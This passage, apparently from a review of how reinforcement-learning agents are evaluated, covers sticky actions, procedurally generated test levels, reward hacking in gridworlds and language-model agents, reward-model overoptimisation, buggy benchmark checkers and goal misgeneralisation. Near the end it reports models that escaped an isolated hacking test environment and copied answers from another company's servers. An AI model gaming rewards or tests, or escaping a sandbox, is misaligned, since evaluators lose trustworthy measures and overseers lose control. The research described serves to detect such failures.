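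These figures apply to a demanding task, in which the intervals for all eight algorithms had to be right at once and some of the algorithms were nearly equal. A paired test of one modification can need far fewer runs. But the computing time is certainly prohibitive for large benchmarks. At the rate that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for the full set of Atari games, 100 runs per game would take one graphics processor about 55 years.

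One way to reduce the computing each researcher must do is to share training runs. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) presents a public archive of nearly 25,000 runs, which took 72,000 hours in total. Each record includes the settings, the software versions and the exact command, with its seed, so that others can repeat the run. In one test of the archive, researchers changed how PPO estimates the value of a state. They compared the new version with existing runs of ordinary PPO, so they had to add only three runs of the new version on each of 15 environments. The new version did worse than ordinary PPO on Atari and about equally well on the simulated robots and other control tasks.

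An archive can remove almost all the work of running the baseline, but every new algorithm still needs its own runs, and three per environment is very few. If the original team tuned the baseline badly, every comparison that reuses its runs will have the same flaw. Huang and colleagues also warn that different libraries evaluate agents in different ways. Simulators that run on graphics processors make new runs faster, but only for environments that someone has rebuilt for them.

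Another reply is that benchmark rankings are more robust than they look. *Position* (2025), a paper about testing AI systems with human exams, notes that when researchers recreated two famous image-recognition test sets, the programs' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same.

Rankings of reinforcement-learning methods don't always carry over from one test to another. Wu reports a comparison of six ways to control traffic lights. A simple fixed schedule came fifth on a standard benchmark but first on intersections modelled on those of Salt Lake City, where it beat every deep reinforcement-learning method.

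Neither reply addresses the objection that a ranking doesn't explain anything. To explain results, Jordan and colleagues recommend "scientific testing", meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. They demonstrate it by testing exploration methods in a small grid of four rooms, where a reward of 5 is ten steps from the start and a reward of 10 is seventeen steps away.

One method gives the agent a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. When the bonus was too small, the agent tended to settle for the nearer reward. When it was very large, the agent practically ignored the real rewards until the bonus had shrunk. A benchmark could have ranked this method high or low depending on the size of the bonus, without showing why.

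A second method restarts the agent in states it has seldom visited. Over 100 runs, it improved the agent's behaviour across much more of the grid, including places an agent rarely reaches from the usual starting position. This suggests using the method when rewards are far from the start and the experimenter can place the agent wherever it needs to begin, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

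An explanation that holds in four rooms may fail in a large environment with a neural network, so Jordan and colleagues keep benchmarks to check that an idea still works at scale. Castro also wants to keep them, but suggests looking at the Atari games one by one and asking where an algorithm gains, whether those games have something in common, and whether the gain survives a change of settings. Professional designers made the Atari games for people to enjoy, so they are less likely to suit a particular algorithm than environments researchers build for their own experiments.

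## Telling a learned skill from a memorised environment

An agent that wins a fair comparison with many training runs may still only have memorised its environment. Researchers commonly test agents in the same environment used for training. If that environment is deterministic, an agent can earn a high return by repeating a series of moves that worked once.

An open-loop policy is a fixed list of actions that the agent carries out whatever it observes, while a closed-loop policy chooses each action based on what the agent has observed. In the T-shaped maze, the open-loop policy "forward, left, out" works perfectly unless someone moves the exit to the other arm or a wheel slips on the first move.

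### The Brute and sticky actions

The original Atari console had no source of randomness. Early versions of the Arcade Learning Environment reproduced this, so each game always started in the same state and the same joystick moves always had the same result. Machado and colleagues used an algorithm called the Brute to measure how well an agent can perform by exploiting this.

The Brute keeps a tree of all the sequences of actions and observations it has tried. In a deterministic game, trying an action once after a given history shows exactly what follows. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best sequence so far, then replays it, occasionally inserting a random action in search of a better one. It treats every history as a separate state, so it learns nothing about what to do on a similar screen.

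To catch such methods, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. If the agent chooses action a at step t, the simulator executes

A_t = a with probability 1 − ς, and A_t = A_{t−1} with probability ς,

where A_{t−1} is the action it executed at the previous step. They recommend ς = 0.25. An agent that keeps asking for a new action waits a third of a frame for it on average, which hardly troubles one that watches the screen. But a memorised sequence with 20 changes of action has only a 0.3% chance of running exactly on time.

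These are average scores over the last 100 training episodes, after 50 million frames with and without sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
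| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders. In an earlier comparison under different rules, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's scores barely changed.

Researchers had already tried other ways of adding randomness, and Machado and colleagues found drawbacks in each:

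| Method | What it does | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial no-ops | The agent does nothing for a random number of steps at the start | The rest of the game stays deterministic, so the Brute still does well; no effect at all in Freeway |
| Human starts | The agent takes over at a random point in a recorded human game | The rest stays deterministic; scores from different starting points aren't comparable |
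| Random action noise | The simulator sometimes substitutes a random action | One wrong move can be fatal, for instance at the edge of the pyramid in Q\*bert |
| Random frame skips | Each action lasts a random number of frames | The agent can't react until the action ends |

With sticky actions, an agent near the edge in Q\*bert can stop pressing the joystick early and will probably stop in time.

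Later Atari work adopted the method, including the 100,000-step benchmark as described in *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The weakness also appears outside Atari. *UniMASK* (2022) reports that fitting a network to a single recorded trajectory earned a fairly good reward in standard simulated-robot tasks but did extremely badly in a maze with random start and goal positions.

### Memorised mazes

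Sticky actions catch an agent that ignores the screen, but an agent can also use the screen to recognise a level it has memorised. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this with small mazes in which an agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. A number fixes the layout of each maze, so the experimenters could train agents on one set of mazes and test them on another. The best possible return was always 2.1. In the simplest mazes, the best agents with convolutional networks, a design suited to images, averaged:

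| Training mazes | Return on training mazes | Return on new mazes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The training returns are identical, so nobody could tell from them which agents had learned to handle mazes in general.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues made each object in each training maze good or bad at random, so an agent could do well only by remembering individual mazes. The agents still reached a return of 2.0 on 1,000 such mazes, but scored about −0.1 on ordinary new ones.

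The experimenters then retested agents on their training mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions, or both. Agents that had failed on new mazes still scored highly. A repeated move puts the agent only a square or so off its path, and the network can carry on from there as before. Adding randomness to a test therefore can't replace testing on new mazes.

### Generalisation over a distribution of environments

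To define generalisation exactly, we need a distribution μ over environments, such as all the mazes a program can generate, with their probabilities. If J_c(π) is the expected return of policy π in environment c, the quantity of interest is

J_μ(π) = E[J_c(π)], with c drawn from μ.

The experimenter draws training environments from μ and separately draws test environments. The average return on the test environments is an unbiased estimate of J_μ(π), because those environments had no influence on the policy. The average on the training environments is usually too high, for much the same reason that the best score among many hyperparameter settings overstates how good that setting is. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the generalisation gap as the training return minus the test return.

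"Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no practice in the test environments, a condition *Explore-Go* (2024) also states. An earlier benchmark built from *Sonic the Hedgehog* levels allowed a million steps of practice on the test levels, so it measured how quickly an agent adapted as well as what it already knew.

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of test environments as well as the number of episodes. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 67% of levels and always fails on the rest. The standard error is 4.7 percentage points with 100 test levels and 0.5 with 10,000, however often the agent plays each level.

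A learning algorithm can also overfit an environment, even if every agent it trains starts untrained. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) points out that a designer with a simulator can try any number of settings on it. In the extreme case, the designer could submit a "learning algorithm" for Mountain Car that already contains the best policy, and it would beat every algorithm that really learns.

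Whiteson and colleagues propose testing each algorithm on environments drawn from a distribution, so that the designer can't know in advance which ones will be used. They randomly distorted the observations in Mountain Car and two other small tasks, tuned three kinds of algorithm on 25 versions of each task, and tested them on 100 others. One algorithm estimated the range of its observations as it ran. It did about as well as one given the right range for each version, and far better than one using a single range wide enough for all versions. On a single environment, the designer could have looked up the range, and the ability to adapt would have seemed useless. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the comparison to favour the adaptive method.

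Designers who know the distribution can tailor an algorithm to it. That is fine when the distribution is the one they care about, but it may be only a guess, for instance about the winds a helicopter will meet. For such cases, Whiteson and colleagues suggest keeping the distribution secret, which requires a trusted third party and mainly suits competitions. The organisers of a 2020 contest did something similar by creating four new games to evaluate the entries, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021).

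Patterson and colleagues point out that someone who wants to control one particular physical system has no collection of similar systems to test on first. Simulators that resemble it might serve instead, but the results would also have to carry over to the physical world.

### How many levels an agent needs

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to measure the gap. The player starts at the left, avoids obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin at the far right. (An agent that only heads right will therefore look as if it seeks the coin, but that is a problem of goals rather than memory.) A program generates each level from a seed, so there are billions of levels.

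They trained agents for 256 million steps on sets of different sizes, five times for each size, and tested each agent over 10,000 episodes. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by agents with a small network and with a larger one called IMPALA:

| Training levels | Small, training | Small, new levels | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
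| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, the small network and the IMPALA network both solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. The small network still had a visible gap between its scores on training and new levels when trained on 16,000 levels, whereas IMPALA's gap was under two percentage points at 4,000. The number of levels an agent needs to generalise therefore depends on its network as well as on the game. On randomly generated mazes, an IMPALA network with added memory solved 99% of its 16,000 training mazes but only 87% of new ones. The gap closed at about 128,000 training mazes.

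Taking random actions during training improved CoinRun results on new levels more than any other remedy tried, such as altering the images. This doesn't conflict with the maze experiments, because randomness in training can help an agent learn a general skill even though adding randomness to a test can fail to reveal that an agent hasn't learned one.

One game may be unusual, so *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) followed CoinRun with Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate their own levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. Training on that many levels takes a lot of computation, so the standard test uses 500, or 200 in an easier mode. These numbers are deliberately too small to close the gap, which leaves room for better methods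 to show an improvement.

The same paper describes an experiment that imitated the usual Atari set-up. Agents always met the levels in one fixed order and had to complete each before seeing the next. In most games they became competent on the first several levels, which looked like real progress. Shuffling the order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

### Procgen in 2025 and 2026

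Researchers still use both tests. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses Procgen to test agents that practise inside a learned model of the game, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) keeps the 200 training levels of Procgen's easy mode. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trains CoinRun agents on only 20 levels and tests them on 500 new ones to find out whether an agent's weights predict how well it generalises.

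The generalization gap is hard to interpret on its own, since an agent that fails everywhere has a gap of zero. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) recommends also reporting random play's score on the same levels. In Heist, which gives a reward of 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise, agents trained with PPO for 25 million steps scored 6.94 on their training levels, where random play scored 3.54. On new levels the agents scored 3.00 and random play scored 3.15, so the extra skill on the training levels brought no measurable benefit there.

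Keshari's agents were weaker than usual in several games, partly because he left out a standard rescaling of rewards. But by his reading of the original Procgen results, the agents there also ended close to chance on new levels of Heist, so his set-up probably doesn't explain his agents' poor result in that game.

The way an agent picks its actions during the test can decide the result. PPO learns a probability for each action, and the tester can either sample actions according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In the game Miner, the same networks scored 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. One plausible reason is that an agent that never acts randomly can repeat a failing move forever. Keshari examined the code behind twelve earlier Procgen papers. Eleven tested agents on new levels, and all eleven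 sampled actions, but in nine the evaluation code did not explicitly specify the method.

### Training a language model on the test questions

Benchmarks for language models usually come with separate training and test questions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much a model would gain by practising on the test questions themselves. They trained one copy of a model by reinforcement learning on the training questions and another on the test questions, then gave both the test. The Oracle Performance Gap is

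OPG = (P_test − P_train) / P_test,

where P_test is the accuracy of the copy that practised on the test questions and P_train that of the other copy. Unlike the generalisation gap, which compares one agent's scores on two sets of environments, it compares two models on one set of questions. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | OPG |
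| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler (mixed mathematics) | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53% |

The gap also stayed near zero with a second learning algorithm, another family of models and three more sets of reasoning questions.

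Chen and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are too repetitive to measure generalisation, because seeing the test in advance gives no advantage. But the same result could also mean that the models have generalised. If a model learns something that applies to all questions from a distribution, practising on one sample from it should be about as useful as practising on another. The performance gap would then be near zero, as it is for CoinRun agents trained on enough levels.

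The copy trained on the test questions also doesn't represent a model that has memorised them well, because full memorisation would score 100% and this copy scored 74% on MATH. Reinforcement learning rewarded it only for correct answers it had found itself, so it would be hard for it to memorise an answer it never found. The gap would also be small if both sets of questions had leaked to the model before this training began, and the result doesn't rule that out.

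Supervised training, in which the model imitates written solutions, produced much larger gaps, such as 35% on MATH. But on MATH and GSM8K, the model scored lower after supervised training than before it, whichever set it practised on, so the contrast with reinforcement learning is hard to interpret on those two benchmarks.

What the near-zero gap does establish is narrower. More questions from the same source won't reveal whether the model can cope with anything else.

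### New instances and new kinds of task

A new instance of a task is one that the training distribution could have produced, such as another CoinRun level from the same generator, while a new kind of task falls outside that distribution, such as CoinRun with the joystick reversed. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction for environments that differ in a numerical setting. If an agent trains with poles between 0.5 and 1.5 metres long, a test at 0.9 metres measures interpolation, and a test at 2 metres measures extrapolation, which is harder.

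The language-model benchmarks have no generator to define what counts as new, so Chen and colleagues tried several substitutes. First they sorted mathematics problems into five difficulty levels and trained a separate model on each. The models' average scores over all levels were nearly equal, from 78.6% to 80.1%. On the hardest problems, however, the model trained on that level scored 64%, while the model trained on the easiest scored 52%.

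They take this as evidence that training on hard problems carries over to easy ones but not the reverse. However, the 64% is for problems the model had trained on. In a second experiment with fresh problems, the corresponding scores at the hardest level were 52.5% and 50%, and the untrained model also scored 50%. A smaller model did show a substantial advantage from hard training problems, scoring 47.5% against 32.5%.

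Next they trained models on 2,000 problems with similar wording and content, and tested them on five sets of 80 problems, each less similar to the training problems than the one before. Compared with the untrained model, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the closest set and 1.25 on the fourth, and lost 2.5 on the most distant. A loss of 2.5 points is only two problems out of 80, so the steady decline across the sets is better evidence than the loss on the last one. The smaller model showed the same decline.

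The last test changed a rule. One problem states that addition and subtraction now come before multiplication and division, and asks for (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under the new rule, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6, the denominator is −2, and the answer is 3. The model followed the usual order and answered 1. Its accuracy was 41.2% on a set of such problems and 74.8% on ordinary ones. Three reviewers checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 5–7% of them ambiguous or unsolvable, far too few to explain the drop.

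Whether a problem that changes the order of operations is a new instance or a new kind depends on the distribution we have in mind. It is a new kind compared with ordinary mathematics problems, where the order never changes. If the distribution is all problems that state their own rules, it is another instance, and a model that ignores the stated rule lacks the skill being tested.

The model applied the unfamiliar rule in about two fifths of cases, so Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that it recites patterns instead of reasoning. They also don't report how the model scored on the altered problems before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether the training caused the habit of reciting. Zhang and colleagues mention a bicycle whose front wheel turns the opposite way from its handlebars, which can take an experienced cyclist months to master. The cyclist's early falls don't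 mean that he had memorised particular streets. To test whether a model can learn to follow any rule a problem states, an experimenter could train it on problems with some altered rules and test it on problems with others.

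## When a high score is not the behaviour that was wanted

An agent can handle new levels, beat other agents in a fair comparison and still not do what its makers wanted. This can happen because the reward the agent trains on, the score the evaluator records and the outcome people want can all differ.

Suppose a robot has to put ten pieces of litter in a bin. In training, it gets a reward of 1 whenever a piece drops into the bin. The evaluator scores it by photographing the floor afterwards and counting how many of the ten pieces are gone.

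An early version of the robot bins eight pieces and leaves two on the floor. A later version bins the same five pieces three times, tipping them out in between, and knocks the other five under a sofa while driving back and forth.

| | Early version | After more training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 8 | 15 |
| Evaluator's score | 8 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |
| Litter in the bin at the end | 8 | 5 |

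The reward counts the same piece of litter more than once, and the score misses litter under the sofa because the camera can't see there. Fixing both faults might still not be enough. If the bin was always by the door during training, the robot may have learned to carry litter to the door rather than to the bin, in which case it will keep doing so after somebody moves the bin.

### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

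In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progressing around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

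OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. If random play scores zero or more, this agent's human-normalised score is at least 1.2, which looks like better-than-human racing in a table of results.

DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward, which is given for intermediate steps to make learning easier. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning roughly that the agent loses whatever it gained by moving towards a favoured state if it moves back.

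Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, rebuilt the race on a small grid. The track has eight squares, four marked with arrows. Entering an arrow square clockwise earns 3 points, and every step subtracts 1. A lap earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points in eight steps, and stepping on and off a single arrow earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two steps. Over an episode of 100 steps, both strategies earn about 50 points, but lapping the track completes twelve laps while stepping on and off one arrow completes none.

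Each gridworld also has a performance function, a second score that measures what the designers want and is never shown to the agent. In the boat race, it is the number of clockwise laps minus the number of anticlockwise ones. In another gridworld, the agent has to water tomatoes and gets a reward for every tomato that looks watered. It can also put a bucket over its head, which makes all the tomatoes look watered to it. The performance function counts only the tomatoes that are really watered.

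Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each gridworld. Both learned to earn high rewards in these two gridworlds by going back and forth on the boat track and using the bucket, but they performed badly on the hidden measure.

The result is a weak criticism of the algorithms, because they did what they were built to do and nobody told the agents about laps or real tomatoes. But the designers of a real system also find it hard to put everything they want into a reward, and the hidden measure shows them when they have failed.

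In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of the gridworlds. Each episode lasts 50 steps, so a model can earn a reward of about 25 either by going around the track or by stepping back and forth.

| Model in the boat race | Reward | Hidden score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, not trained on the task | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Two smaller Qwen models after reinforcement learning on the reward | about 22 | about 0 |
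| GPT-5-mini, not trained on the task | 9.4 | 12.7 |

The trained models earn almost as much reward as the one that completes laps. Çağatan and Zhao attribute their failure to complete laps to their initial competence, because they find the nearest reward immediately and settle on it before trying a lap. The prompts didn't mention the goal, which explains part of the failure in untrained models. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half of what the best model achieved without being told.

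### Optimising a learned reward too far

For many language tasks nobody can write down a reward, so developers train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and use its predictions to train the language model. The reward model is right about most ordinary answers, but training pushes the language model towards the answers with the highest ratings, and some of those ratings are wrong.

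Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus independent noise, where quality and noise are both normally distributed with mean zero and the same spread. Answers that score 4 then have an average true quality of 2. The same effect makes the best of many hyperparameter settings look better than it is. An evaluator who reuses the training reward as the score will therefore overestimate the improvement. The evaluation needs a measure whose errors could not be exploited during training.

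Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how large the problem becomes. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the language model's gold score.

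The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The simple noise described above would only have slowed the gold score's rise, so something else must also have gone wrong. For example, the proxy may have failed on unusual answers.

The curves have simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. One way to optimise is best-of-n, where the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The gold score is then

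R = d(α − βd),

and with reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here for illustration, best-of-n gives:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were little better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, only had the same effect as stopping training earlier in these experiments, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

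In practice, developers have no gold model, and the proxy score doesn't show where the peak is. They can look for it by collecting fresh human ratings at several points in training. Doing without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem, because *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticises earlier work for taking the proxy as given, and examines how far a model can safely move for a given amount of preference data.

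*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a gridworld in which an agent is meant to water tomatoes. The reward model learned from 1,800 comparisons in which visiting more tomato squares was always better. It therefore rewarded the agent for being on a tomato square, so the agent stayed on one instead of watering all the tomatoes.

### Checkers that accept failures and reject successes

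Many benchmarks use a program to decide whether an attempt succeeded. Let p be an agent's true success rate, a the share of successes that the checker rejects, and b the share of failures that it accepts. The measured rate is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

If the checker's error rates, a and b, are the same for two agents, the measured difference between the agents is 1 − a − b times the true difference. As long as a + b is below 1, the errors shrink the difference but can't reverse the agents' order. The order could then reverse only if the error rates differed between the agents.

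Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, found such cases among robots controlled by networks that turn images and instructions into movements. Several methods speed up these networks by approximating their calculations. This shouldn't make a robot more skilful, yet on some simulated tasks the accelerated versions scored higher than the original. The researchers examined seven benchmarks and found 22 bugs and four design limitations. These are success rates in per cent before and after corrections:

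| Task | Fault | Original network | An accelerated version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a shoe on a mat | Rejected shoes that pointed right, though the instruction named no direction | 65 → 74 | 68 → 69 |
| Drop a bottle in a bin | Accepted a bottle that the robot had knocked off the table | 24 → 24 | 28 → 22 |
| Place a fan | Gave the fan an unrealistic mass | 40 → 38 | 61 → 33 |
| A group of LIBERO-PRO tasks | Bugs in the benchmark | 0.4 → 53.2 | 0.6 → 52.2 |

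If the corrected shoe checker is right, the old one had rejected about 12% of the original network's successes and 1% of the accelerated version's. The old checker required the shoe to point in a particular direction, which the accelerated version had copied from its training demonstrations.

In the last row, the original network moves from last place to first, but the order means little because all four methods were within about a point of each other both before and after. More importantly, the bugs had made the tasks nearly impossible for every method. In one LIBERO-PRO task, for instance, the instruction was to turn a stove on, but the checker required it to be off.

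The leads of two to five points after correction are also too small to show which method is better unless there were many test episodes. The search also began with tasks on which accelerated methods did suspiciously well, so it was more likely to find faults that favoured those methods. The fan result is the most striking, because a 21-point deficit became a five-point lead.

A score that adds up penalties can mislead in the same way. CAGE Challenge 4 is a simulated computer network that a team of agents defends against a scripted attacker. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) reran the two standard defenders, KEEP and H-MARL, which scored −187.32 and −136.43.

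The simulator deducts one point whenever a defender orders a "Restore", which wipes and reinstalls a machine. The reward tables in the benchmark's instructions omit this deduction, but it accounts for 40.3 points of the 50.89-point gap between the two defenders. Without it, H-MARL would still lead by about 10.6 points. That lead is smaller than the variation between tests of the identical KEEP policy, whose scores differed by as much as 14.9 points because the evaluation script doesn't fix the policy's random choices.

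There is a reason for the charge, since reinstalling a machine takes it out of service. But the simulator also charges for orders that it discards because the agent is still busy with an earlier one. Both defenders normally wait until they are free before giving another order. When Rice and colleagues switched off this precaution in H-MARL, its score fell to −282.41, more than twice as far below zero as before, although it carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes.

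Rice and colleagues also examined five published tables that compare defenders or attackers on this benchmark. None gave all the details needed to tell whether its scores were comparable.

### The right reward and another goal

In CoinRun, the coin is normally at the far right of every level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

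The reward here was correct, giving 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The boat agent kept earning points by circling, but the CoinRun agents lost reward as soon as the coin moved. They still had their skill, unlike an agent that falls into the first pit. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

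Training on more varied levels helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. A maze required more variation, because the agent kept using the reward's usual location as a guide until the training locations covered quite a large region.

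These results limit what a test under training conditions can establish. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides levels into those that distinguish the true goal from a proxy, such as "go right", and those that don't. If a share α of the test levels distinguish them, an agent that follows the proxy loses at most α from its success rate. With α = 0.1%, the loss is at most 0.1 percentage points, too small to notice. If 90% of the levels the agent encounters after release distinguish them, it can lose 90 points.

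With α = 0, a high score on new levels from the training generator is good evidence that the agent will do well on more levels of the same kind. It is no evidence about whether the agent is pursuing the coin, even if the experimenter tests a million levels. To find that out, the experimenter has to separate things that always went together in training.

That requires guessing which things to separate and deciding what the right behaviour would be. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It usually chose the gem. Its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice is a mistake only if the designers meant shape.

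### Frontier models that game their tests

The most capable language models also find ways to score well without doing the task. Çağatan and Zhao cite several reports from 2025, including one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and note that most known cases were discovered only after they had happened.

*Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more serious case. OpenAI was testing two models on a benchmark of hacking skill, with some of their usual refusals reduced for the test. The models got out of the isolated test environment and reached the answers on another company's servers instead of working on the set problems.

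A checker that compares only final answers would count copied solutions as solved problems. The models had shown considerable hacking skill, but a high score obtained this way would not measure their ability to solve the benchmark problems. The evaluator would need a record of the models' actions to tell which solutions were copied.

### Extra measures, rollouts and baselines

The most direct remedy is to evaluate the agent with a measure that plays no part in training, such as laps completed in the boat race. The measure stays independent only as long as developers don't use it to choose between versions of the agent, because trying a hundred versions and keeping the one that does best on it is also a way of optimising it.

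An extra measure can also be ambiguous. Rice and colleagues calculated how often KEEP restored a machine that needed it. The figure was 45.6% if "needed it" meant that the attacker was on the machine just before the Restore finished, and 71.6% if it meant only that an alert had named the machine since its last repair.

Reading rollouts can catch errors in the extra measure. One gridworld tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score on it. Çağatan and Zhao read the model's reasoning and found that it had mistaken the square where it could be switched off for an object to collect, and so had walked into it.

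Recording episodes and reading the records both take time. On one robot benchmark, recording video raised the time per episode from 86 to 160 seconds. Chen and colleagues instead plotted where the objects had moved, marked the region the checker accepts, and watched only the suspicious cases. The record must also include the events being checked. CAGE 4's evaluation script saves the actions that agents carry out and shows a discarded order as "Sleep", so nobody could have counted the discarded orders from its output.

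A do-nothing baseline is easy to run and reveals points that an agent gets without acting. In the kitchen benchmark RoboCasa, the starting counter and the destination could be the same object, so a robot asked to move something between them had succeeded before it moved. Testing a robot that stood still would have exposed the bug. The baseline also gives other scores a point of comparison. Doing nothing in CAGE 4 scores −6,592.68, so both standard defenders prevent about 97% or more of that loss.

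But the same baseline, doing nothing, makes the circling boat look good. On the grid, a boat that stays put for 100 steps scores −100, while one that goes back and forth over an arrow scores about 50. Doing nothing is also a poor standard for judging side effects when it would lead to a bad outcome. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent penalised for every difference from that outcome might avoid its task, or complete it and then undo the result.

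## Finding rare failures

An agent can score well on the right measure and still do serious harm once in many thousands of episodes. Such rare events barely change the average return. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 per trip, but on one trip in 10,000 it knocks somebody over and earns nothing. Its expected return is 99.99 per trip, compared with 100 for a robot that never hits anyone.

A larger penalty helps only if the event occurs during the test, and a test can easily miss it, just as ten training runs can miss PuddleWorld's rare bad runs. If a collision gives a return of −100,000, the robot's expected return falls to about 90, but a test of 1,000 trips has a 90% chance of including no collisions, in which case the average return is exactly 100.

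### The rule of three

A test without failures still limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. If an agent fails in a share p of episodes, the probability that n independent episodes include no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

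p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. An agent with that failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million episodes. To lower the bound to one in a million, the experimenter needs three million episodes without a failure.

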